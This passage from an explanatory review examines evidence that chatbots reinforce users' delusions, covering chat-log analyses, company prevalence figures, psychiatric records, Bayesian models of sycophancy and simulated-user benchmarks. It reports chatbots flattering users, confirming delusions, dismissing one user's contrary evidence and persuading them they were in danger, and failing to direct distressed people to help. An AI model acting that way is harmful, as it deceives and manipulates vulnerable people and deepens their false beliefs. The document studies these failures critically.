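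The gap in exposure is therefore very large, but it can't be used to estimate the difference in effect. The first message endorsing a delusion might matter far more than the thousandth, or the influence might build up only after many such messages. Experiments with six exchanges can't show which is true. Very short logs are also hard to interpret, because the five smallest each contain a single conversation and may be only part of what the person wrote to a chatbot.

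### Who led and who followed

The logs contain examples of users influencing the chatbot and of the chatbot influencing users. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality and received increasingly baseless claims about physics. Another asked the chatbot to disregard reality. In a third log, the chatbot's wrong explanation of physics led the user to believe they had invented a way to see into the future.

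*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly all of the same messages to measure these influences statistically. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation continues. They estimated how strong each effect was at first and how many messages the influenced party sent before it halved.

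| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Messages until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The user's immediate effect on the chatbot was about four and a half times as large as the chatbot's effect on the user, but it faded sooner, and after about two more messages the chatbot's effect was larger.

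The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest on average, adding 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that its next message will endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp jumps in delusional content and chatbots then sustain it. This supports theories in which users and chatbots reinforce each other.

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user at all, the researchers removed that influence from the model and fitted it again. The simpler model predicted users' messages much less well, with a test statistic of 2,988, when chance alone would produce about 3. Chance therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the chatbot's words may still not have caused the user's. A change of subject, a sleepless night or a worsening mood could also make several messages in a row delusional.

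The labelling could also exaggerate the connection. Gemini labelled each message using the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The chatbot's measured influence on the user also halves within a single message. The model describes changes from one message to the next, which may differ from how a conviction lasts for weeks.

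### Why the cases cannot prove causation

None of the records described here includes a comparison group. Chatbots praised or encouraged the 19 users in 65% of their messages, but they may praise other heavy users just as often. If so, praise alone could not explain why these people developed delusions, though it might contribute when combined with something rarer, such as a tendency to mania.

Selection makes this worse, because the sample depends on what people blamed for the harm as well as on whether they were harmed. Someone who became delusional while using ChatGPT but blamed stress or drugs would have had little reason to join a support group for people harmed by AI. Lawyers and journalists also look for cases where the chatbot seems to have played a large part. The collected cases could therefore look much more alike, and much more clearly caused by chatbots, than a full set of crises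 would.

Long chatbot conversations about a world-changing discovery can also be a symptom of mania rather than its cause, since people in a manic episode tend to sleep less, talk more and find great significance in their own ideas. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. A person who would once have heard messages in a broadcast might now find them in a chatbot's replies. The comparison is limited, though, because a chatbot can also answer the person's questions and congratulate them on their discovery.

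Memory can also distort the accounts given in interviews and lawsuits. After a crisis, people look for an explanation and may adopt one from other users' stories. Moore and colleagues say that interviews with many of their participants matched the chat logs, and that journalists had confirmed real-life events described in some of them. This is good evidence that people remembered the events correctly, but they could still be wrong about the cause.

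Transcripts don't rely on memory, but they aren't complete either. When a ChatGPT user edits a message or asks for a different reply, the conversation splits into branches, and Moore and colleagues analysed only one branch of each conversation. A user might reject three sceptical answers before accepting an enthusiastic one, but the analysed branch would show the chatbot agreeing immediately. The missing branches could show how much of the chatbot's agreement users had selected themselves.

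Even so, a transcript can settle disputes in a lawsuit about what the chatbot wrote, whether it suggested outside help, and whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned an idea in that conversation. It can also show what happened when someone else raised an objection. In one of the 19 logs, a user who thought the AI might be sentient brought it articles and accounts from people they knew suggesting otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had tried to suppress.

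## Population data and self-selection

The crisis records lack a denominator, a count of everyone who talks to chatbots in much the same way. That number could be large. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% for companionship.

AI companies have published figures on warning signs across all their users, and psychiatrists have published figures on them across their patients. None of these figures measures how often chatbots cause harm.

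### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

The most widely cited estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

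The same person can appear in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Based on roughly 800 million weekly users, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that about 560,000 people a week could be showing signs of psychosis or mania, and that 1.2 million could fall into each of the other two groups.

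These are weekly totals. If the same 560,000 people showed signs every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

The count includes some people flagged by mistake, which OpenAI says it must accept to catch enough real cases. If one user in 10,000 is psychotic, a detector that catches every such user but also wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000 would flag about ten false cases for every real one. A real detector can also miss people, such as those who hide their symptoms or stop writing to ChatGPT when they become ill.

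Even a perfect count would not measure harm, which is a difference between two rates:

harm caused = rate of crises among users − rate among the same people without the chatbot

OpenAI's figures roughly indicate the first rate but don't measure the second. They include people whose mania began before they opened ChatGPT and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. It doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after the update, so the estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT's replies to these users fell short. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent normal traffic. Clinicians who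 rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

The estimates describe ChatGPT in autumn 2025, when GPT-5 was the default model. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres had their crises in spring 2025, and most of the chats in the 19 users' logs were with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable, so a change in these percentages could come from better detection rather than a change in users' health.

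### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's data also cover the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

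Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

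The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making remarks like "it wasn't me".

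These rates come closer to measuring harm than OpenAI's do, but they have no comparison group. Someone who thanks Claude for opening their eyes might have reached the same belief through an online forum. Sharma and colleagues say the rates are probably a lower bound, because people often don't return to a chatbot to report what happened next.

Classification errors could make the rates too high or too low. The initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The main classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a moderate case labelled severe still counts as agreement. When severe cases are rarer than one in 1,000, a few such mistakes can inflate the severe total considerably.

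The 0.076% can't be compared with OpenAI's similar 0.07%, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people. A single heavy user can have dozens of conversations in a week.

The distortion seldom came from Claude inventing false information. More often, Claude validated what users already believed, and users asked for that validation and built on it. This may be the most useful finding for explaining the crisis cases. In most groups of similar conversations in the study, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, but it mostly stayed at the same level when users wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages.

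This is evidence of something like a delusional spiral outside the small sample of people who reported harm. However, the researchers traced this pattern only in conversations already flagged for moderate or severe distortion, so their results don't show how often a user asks for validation, gets it, and then forgets the idea.

Actual distortion was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, dependent on Claude or emotionally attached to it, or who treated it as an authority. The associations were strongest for attachment and for treating Claude as an authority. That fits the idea that a relationship makes a chatbot more influential, but a single transcript can't show whether the attachment came before the distortion. The classifier also rated distortion and these user characteristics from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both.

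### Psychiatric notes from Denmark

Clinical records cover people with a diagnosed illness. Researchers in Aarhus searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen, read the notes independently and agreed that 38 patients' chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

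Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure by coincidence. The 54,000 patients include people who never used a chatbot and users whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, but staff are probably more likely to write down a patient's chatbot use when it worries them.

The right denominator would be the number of patients who used chatbots, but nobody knows that number. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents in general surveys and samples of chatbot users used chatbots for mental health, but notes that estimates for clinical populations are largely absent.

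In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right that such cases are undercounted. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes comes from staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers say they have not shown that chatbots caused the harm, but Østergaard still thinks the evidence is strong enough to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Everyone in the records was already in psychiatric care, so the records are better evidence about chatbots worsening an illness than about chatbots making healthy people ill.

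### How users select themselves

In all of these data, people chose how much to use a chatbot, whether to continue after it agreed with them, and what to talk about. Each choice can make the chatbot look more influential than it is, but can also distinguish people whom the chatbot does influence more.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health. It also lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as possible harms that may come before a more obvious breakdown. But heavy use can also be an early symptom of an illness such as mania, and a survey would find the same correlation either way.

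People who keep talking to a chatbot after it affirms them are a self-selected group. If a chatbot praises the odd theories of a million people and nine in ten lose interest after each session, 1,000 remain after three sessions. If those who stay are the ones who found the praise most convincing, the long conversations will be full of believers, even if the praise never changed anyone's mind.

Some evidence suggests that people like this kind of reply. In user feedback on Claude's replies, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. But leaving feedback is optional, so these ratings come from another self-selected group. The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data also rose over the year to late 2025, especially after May. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and one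 possibility is that different people began leaving feedback.

Self-selection in which doubters leave and firm believers stay can't explain why one person becomes more certain during a conversation. Brooks kept asking whether his discovery was real, so he was not simply a firm believer who stayed. Selection could still play a subtler part if the people who keep writing to the chatbot are those whose conviction is already growing for some other reason.

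Someone who brings their own theory to a chatbot already half believes it and may be prepared to act on it. Experiments that assign topics allow fairer comparisons between groups, but they exclude much of what makes the crisis cases dangerous.

### An older conflict between experiments and surveys

Media researchers in the 1950s had the opposite problem. Their experiments found that a single message could change many people's opinions, while surveys of real audiences found that mass communication changed few. In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland argued that the experiments and surveys covered different situations, so both results could be correct.

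Two of his reasons largely apply to chatbots. Experimenters tended to measure opinions right after the message, before the effect could fade, and the effect also faded in the political experiments with AI. They also tended to pick subjects on which opinions change easily, while surveys asked about commitments people had held for years. The hidden-aim experiments with unfamiliar books and invented funds resemble the old experiments in this respect.

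Neither reason helps explain why the crisis cases look so much worse than the experiments, since both, if anything, predict weaker effects outside the laboratory. They also fit the crisis cases imperfectly, because an effect has little chance to fade when the user resumes the conversation every morning, and a newly invented theory of numbers isn't a long-held commitment.

Hovland pointed out that everyone in an experiment hears the message, including people who would normally avoid it. Real audiences mostly choose messages they already agree with, so a 1950s radio speech had little left to change in its listeners' views. With a chatbot, agreement can instead lead to further persuasion, because the chatbot can elaborate on an idea the user already holds and give them something new to believe in its next reply.

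Outside the laboratory, audiences discussed persuasive messages with friends and family, which could weaken the messages' effect or bring people back to the views of their group. Private conversations with a chatbot may never reach anyone else, so they can lack this check.

The most important difference may be who was sampled. The surveys Hovland discussed sampled people whether or not the media had affected them, whereas crisis files contain only people for whom something went wrong. The closest modern equivalent to those surveys is the data from OpenAI and Anthropic, where severe signs are rare. Much of the apparent reversal since 1959 therefore comes from comparing the average experimental participant with the most extreme users of a product. The company data aren't an exact equivalent of the surveys, because the companies counted signs of trouble rather than changes of opinion. Small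 shifts in belief could be very common among ordinary users without appearing in these figures.

### Choosing a listener, then getting one at random

Researchers can separate a chatbot's effect from the traits of people who seek one out by asking participants what they prefer, then assigning them at random. Shi and colleagues did this for emotional support. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies. All participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The first study, with 250 people, ended after this step. In the other two, software randomly assigned each person an AI or human listener regardless of preference, and participants knew which they had before starting a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human listeners received the same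 instructions to be supportive.

Between 63% and 76% of people chose the AI, depending on the study. They expected it to be 1.93 points less judgemental than a stranger on a seven-point scale, and almost as supportive. Those who chose a human expected the two to be equally non-judgemental, and the human to be 2.24 points more supportive.

The main analysis covers the 944 people who shared an experience and completed a usable conversation. Combining choice with random assignment creates four groups, which makes it possible to split up the comparison that an ordinary survey would make:

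gap in a survey = effect of AI on people who choose it + difference between the two kinds of people

A survey includes only people who got the listener they chose, so it compares AI users with people who confided in a human. The experiment also includes people who chose AI but got a human. Comparing them with people who chose AI and got it shows the effect of the AI. They can also be compared with people who chose a human and got one, which shows how the two kinds of people differ when both have a human listener. The table applies these comparisons to ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Its last row is the third row minus the first.

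| Comparison | Enjoyment | Wish to continue | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI versus human, among people who chose AI | +1.09 | +1.15 | +1.22 |
| AI versus human, among people who chose a human | Not significant | Not significant | +0.52 |
| What a survey would find | +1.09 | +1.00 | +1.30 |
| Difference between the two kinds of people | 0.00 | −0.15 | +0.08 |

The last row is close to zero, so people who chose AI responded differently to the AI itself, rather than simply rating everything more generously. A survey would have given a nearly correct estimate of the AI's effect on them, but applying that estimate to everyone else would have overstated the benefit.

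On every measure except satisfaction, only people who had chosen the AI rated it above a human listener. People who had wanted a human were also somewhat more satisfied with the AI, but this difference was significant only when Shi and colleagues combined the two studies. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both groups, according to an automated comparison. People seem to have experienced similar replies differently because of what they had wanted or expected.

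Most of the persuasion trials assign a chatbot without asking whether participants would ever use one, so a trial's average could understate how a chatbot affects the people who seek it out. If Shi and colleagues had ignored choice, they would have found an average effect on satisfaction of about 1.0 points, which is about a fifth lower than the effect on people who wanted the AI and almost twice the effect on people who didn't. The understatement was modest in this experiment, but choosing an AI for five minutes in a paid study is a much weaker form of selection than talking to one for 14 hours a day.

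#### What people chose next

After the conversation, people said which listener they would want for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted a human and among those who had wanted the AI. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice is path-dependent, meaning that talking to one kind of listener makes people more likely to choose that kind again.

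About 68% of the group that got the AI had chosen it beforehand, so the share preferring it barely rose. In the group that got a human, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again, perhaps because the stranger was less judgemental than they had feared. This before-and-after comparison is rough, since the earlier question referred to another participant and the later one to "a human stranger". Still, it suggests that a good conversation with a person can change someone's preference at least as much as a conversation with an AI.

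The random assignment was also imperfect. The software switched people to the AI if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes. Shi and colleagues then excluded about 23% of the people assigned to human conversations, including listeners, and 11% of those assigned to the AI, mostly because of technical problems, lost partners or very short exchanges. They report that including everyone who had a conversation did not substantially change the results.

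#### A month of personal conversations

The 28-day ChatGPT trial, which Shi and colleagues also analysed, randomized the topic, so it can test one form of self-selection, the choice of what to talk about. Participants couldn't choose between talking to an AI and a human, but they said before and after the trial which they would want to talk to about personal issues, and could name both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
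|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because topics were assigned at random, the differences between groups are reasonable evidence that personal conversations caused some of the shift towards AI. The groups started from different levels, but the analysis adjusts for this. A more serious problem is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Many of the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in ChatGPT were more likely to drop out of the personal group, the remaining participants would seem more attracted to AI than the original group would have been.

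The open-ended group is the closest to everyday use. Emotional support made up only 9.6% of its conversations, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much. A small amount of personal conversation may be enough, or it may have more effect when people raise the subject themselves. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because participants in the open-ended group chose their own topics.

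Self-selection was also possible within the randomized groups. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. The validation may have caused this preference, but people who already felt comfortable with ChatGPT may have told it more of their problems, giving it more feelings to validate.

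The same design could test whether a chatbot's agreement has more effect on people who want it. Ibrahim and colleagues let participants pick the chatbot they preferred but didn't then assign one at random. Adding random assignment, and letting people bring their own topics, would show whether those who prefer a chatbot that agrees with them become more certain when they are given one than when they aren't.

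## Formal models and simulated users

None of the trials described so far followed anyone through a delusional spiral. Some researchers have instead built mathematical models of how a user's beliefs might change over a long conversation. Others have used language models to simulate vulnerable users and recorded how chatbots reply.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

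1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random according to how strongly they hold it. Someone who is 60% sure of the danger has a 60% chance of saying so, and otherwise says that vaccines are safe.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters the user by reporting evidence for the opinion they just voiced, whether or not that evidence is real. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
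4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Bayes' rule gives the mathematically correct way to adjust a belief to new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

A report has a 3/5 chance of indicating danger if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Each report of danger therefore multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. The overall change in the odds depends only on how many more reports of danger than of safety the user has received.

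| Extra reports of danger | Odds of danger | Belief in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as reaching at least 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Twelve extra reports push confidence past 99%, while eleven leave it just short.

The feedback comes from the first step. One report of danger raises the user's belief in the danger to 60%, which makes them more likely to voice the fear again and get another report that supports it. If the user had said that vaccines were safe, the chatbot would have supported that just as readily.

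Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π. The rate of catastrophic spirals was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot, and reached 50% at π = 1. Rates calculated from the model's rules are roughly 0.7% with no flattery, 3% at π = 0.1 and 31% at π = 0.5. The impartial chatbot's rate is above zero because a run of misleading evidence sometimes occurs by chance.

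The simulations also included a chatbot that made up random evidence, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot at every level of π above zero. In the model, false information is harmful by itself, and more harmful when it is tailored to agree with the user's opinion.

Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of π between 50% and 70% as a rough guide to real chatbots. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, those measurements come from medical and mathematical questions. They may be weak evidence of how often a chatbot supports a user's theory about the universe, which is a reason not to treat the 31% as a forecast.

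### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could still choose what to report but could not make anything up. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with π.

An honest, impartial chatbot reports evidence of danger 40% of the time. A flattering one responding to a user who fears danger can report such evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points to danger, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). That is enough, on average, to push a frightened user further towards the false belief. At π = 1, about 15% of users would spiral, compared with 50% when the chatbot can invent evidence.

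The restriction works this well partly because the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. With ten, more than 99% of the time it could find a true one that supports the fear, so having to tell the truth would hardly limit it. A real chatbot has far more than ten facts available on most subjects, so accuracy alone may protect people less than these simulations suggest.

The second remedy was to warn the user, who then knew exactly how the chatbot flatters people but had to work out from its replies how often it did so. The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of π. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and then declined from 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to notice.

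When the remedies were combined, warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful flatterer than to the one that invented evidence, probably because selective facts are harder to recognize as flattery. Chandra and colleagues compare the truthful flatterer to a prosecutor who can raise a judge's conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, even though the judge knows the strategy.

The researchers describe their rational user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* concludes from this that real people should be expected to do worse. That follows only if real people also have no source of information except the chatbot. The unwarned user also starts with a large mistake, which is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. An ordinary person who distrusts chatbots, or asks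 a doctor, could easily do better than this rational user.

### What a short experiment would miss

The model shows how a short experiment could miss a dangerous process. No simulated user can be more than 77% sure of the falsehood after three rounds, or 99% sure before the twelfth round. At π = 1, users take about 17 rounds on average to become 99% sure of the truth or the falsehood. Many persuasion experiments end after three to ten exchanges, so they would record no catastrophic spirals even if half the participants were heading for one.

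Even in a longer experiment, average belief would show little of how individual users' beliefs change. At π = 1, half the users become certain of the danger and half certain of the safety, so average belief stays at 50%. At π = 0.5, average belief in the falsehood falls from 50% to about 31%, because most users learn the truth, although nearly a third become almost certain of the falsehood. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the chatbot had made people better informed.

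*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves a more general result for a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's current beliefs. Across many rational users, the average belief in each hypothesis does not change, although individual users become more and more certain.

In the same paper's number-rule experiment, 557 people had three rounds to guess the rule. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot, but the standard deviation was 22.7 points, so many people must have gained much more confidence and many others must have lost some. This is compatible with the theory, though ordinary differences between people would also spread the results.

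Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment fits the model less well. The model's users should begin to move apart after only a few affirming replies, but in the experiment, even the more sycophantic chatbot left people with opposite leanings no further apart than if they had had no conversation. Perhaps people give a chatbot's agreement much less weight than the model's users do.

The weight of each report determines how long a spiral takes. Chandra and colleagues chose the likelihoods of 2/5 and 3/5 arbitrarily, and say their qualitative results don't depend much on the exact values, but the timing does. If each report multiplied the odds by 2, seven extra reports would be enough to pass 99%, and some existing experiments would be long enough to detect a spiral. If each multiplied them by only 1.1, it would take 49 extra reports. Researchers therefore can't use the model to work out how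 long their experiments need to be.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The user in the model treats every reply as independent evidence. Chatbots often repeat themselves, and a rational person should count a repeated argument only once. If twelve affirming replies contained only four different arguments, counting each argument once would raise belief to 84% instead of 99%. But real people may not notice the repetition, especially when the chatbot rewords an argument.

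The model also leaves out all other sources of information, such as friends, newspapers and doctors. Suppose the user regularly receives impartial evidence from elsewhere. When they are 60% sure of the falsehood, one piece of outside evidence per chatbot reply is enough, on average, to cancel out the influence of a chatbot that always flatters. When they are 99% sure, it takes about five. If real people behave at all like this, contact with others protects them much more early on than later, when they may also have stopped listening.

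Users in the model also never get bored and leave. If a tenth of the remaining users gave up after each round, only 31% would complete twelve rounds, and they would probably be a self-selected group.

The 99% threshold represents the point at which someone might act dangerously, such as by cancelling a vaccination. But people can act on a belief they are much less sure of, or hold one firmly for years without acting on it. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

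The model also doesn't account for two features of the Brooks case. The user in the model keeps asking about the same fact, whereas ChatGPT kept adding new claims to Brooks's theory. His belief also collapsed after Google's Gemini contradicted it, but in the model a single contrary report would only lower a belief of 99.2% to 98.9%. A sudden collapse makes more sense if he stopped trusting ChatGPT and therefore discounted everything it had told him. The warned user can do something similar, but Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks and Eugene Torres had both suspected their chatbots of flattery earlier and carried on.

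A later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), uses methods from physics and accounts for the user's liking for flattery and the quality of their sources. In this model, flattery amplifies the user's initial bias only above a critical threshold, where opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a little flattery raises the risk. Whether a slightly sycophantic chatbot is harmless therefore depends on the model's assumptions, which only evidence from real users can test.

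### Mutual belief amplification

Psychiatrists have proposed a similar feedback loop with a much less rational user. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) is named after a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In the loop, which the paper calls bidirectional belief amplification, a chatbot validates a user's belief, the user becomes more confident and writes more about it, and those messages become part of the context for the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot's replies therefore become more extreme as well. By contrast, the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model responds only to the user's latest opinion.

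The Oxford-led team also explain why some people would be more vulnerable. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. In the model, someone who counted each report twice would pass 99% after six extra reports instead of twelve. Loneliness, which is more common among people with psychiatric diagnoses, could mean more time with the chatbot and fewer people to contradict it.

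Attachment to the chatbot is central to their account, because people may find a chatbot harder to doubt when they see it as a trusted companion. They concede that direct evidence for this is limited. In one study they cite, a chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did.

Two members of the team say they have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. To test the idea, the team simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose colleagues had gone to lunch without them, and another played the chatbot. The employee's paranoia varied, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

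Each additional point of paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted a 0.37-point rise in the paranoia of the user's reply, and each additional point in the user's message predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's reply. The analysis controlled for how paranoid each side had already been.

This shows that two language models can draw each other into more paranoid conversation, at least when some of them have instructions to be paranoid. It is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because the same language model played both user and chatbot and judged the results. The chat logs of 19 real users are better evidence for the theory. Mehta and colleagues predicted those users' messages better when they allowed for the chatbot's influence, although that analysis could not establish cause either. The influence they measured faded within about one message, whereas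 evidence in Chandra and colleagues' model keeps its full weight forever.

### Tests with simulated vulnerable users

Simulated users are more useful for testing the chatbot's side of the loop, because researchers can test several chatbots with the same simulated person and change one detail at a time. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional people based on 40 reported cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. A language model played each person in 16-turn conversations with six other models. The person became steadily more distressed and eventually mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. In half of the paired scenarios, the person also had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was a god.

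Llama-3.3-70B confirmed the delusion to some degree in 41% of its replies, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in less than 5%. The models recognized distress about equally well with and without a delusion, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the person to help when there was one.

This failure was linked to how far a model had accepted the person's premises, not to how much it had validated their feelings. Telling the models to assess the person's distress before replying didn't solve the problem, but they confirmed the delusion less often when told to look for delusional beliefs and plan a response accordingly. A warm tone therefore seems less dangerous than accepting the person's premises, which is consistent with the experiments on people in which warmth made little difference to judgement.

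Some chatbots become more cautious as a conversation gets longer. 404 Media reports that the safer models did so in a test of five models with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro performed worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed best. For *DelusionEval*, by contrast, Moore and colleagues replayed chat logs and found that a longer history generally made delusional replies more common. The earlier replies in those logs came from a different chatbot that had already endorsed the delusion, so the tested model had to contradict the earlier replies instead of resisting the delusion from the start.

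The *CoMPASS* (2026) benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment over several turns. It distinguishes this from sycophancy, such as agreeing with a false mathematical claim, because a chatbot can show either behaviour without the other.

#### How realistic the tests are

These methods can mislead even as tests of chatbots. Most of them use a model's programming interface (API), while the public uses an app with its own hidden instructions and features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences. In the app, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did.

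Moore and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they gave GPT-4o excerpts from the real logs, most of which GPT-4o had written. The new replies showed delusional behaviour 50% of the time, compared with 86% for the originals. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers had picked harmful excerpts and a second attempt will usually be less extreme. But the original chatbot may also have had memories or instructions that the test lacked, in which case such tests underestimate the risk.

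Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that they disclose more, give more positive feedback, are more easily satisfied, and are poor at deciding when to end a conversation. This could bias a test in either direction. An eager simulated user might lead a chatbot into a delusion that a real person would have abandoned. But one that discloses more gives the chatbot clearer warning signs than a person who hides their symptoms.

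More importantly, a simulated user has no beliefs to measure. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts to make them more realistic, and tracks how their delusion-related language changes during conversations with three models. But a language model still writes the users' replies, so if the replies become more delusional, that may reflect the model's own tendency to continue a story, which is what the researchers want to study in the chatbot.

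The tests can therefore show that one chatbot endorses delusions ten times as often as another, which a developer can act on, but not that it causes ten times as many delusions. How many it causes depends on how much weight people give to each endorsement, and Chandra and colleagues had to choose that number arbitrarily.

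## What research ethics rules out

No ethics committee would approve an experiment that gave people at risk of psychosis a chatbot that endorsed their delusions, let them talk to it for as long as they liked, and counted how many had crises. That experiment would be the most direct way to measure how much a chatbot's endorsements matter. The rules that prohibit it also prevent much milder experiments from reproducing the conditions in the crisis cases.

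### Consent, risk and stopping

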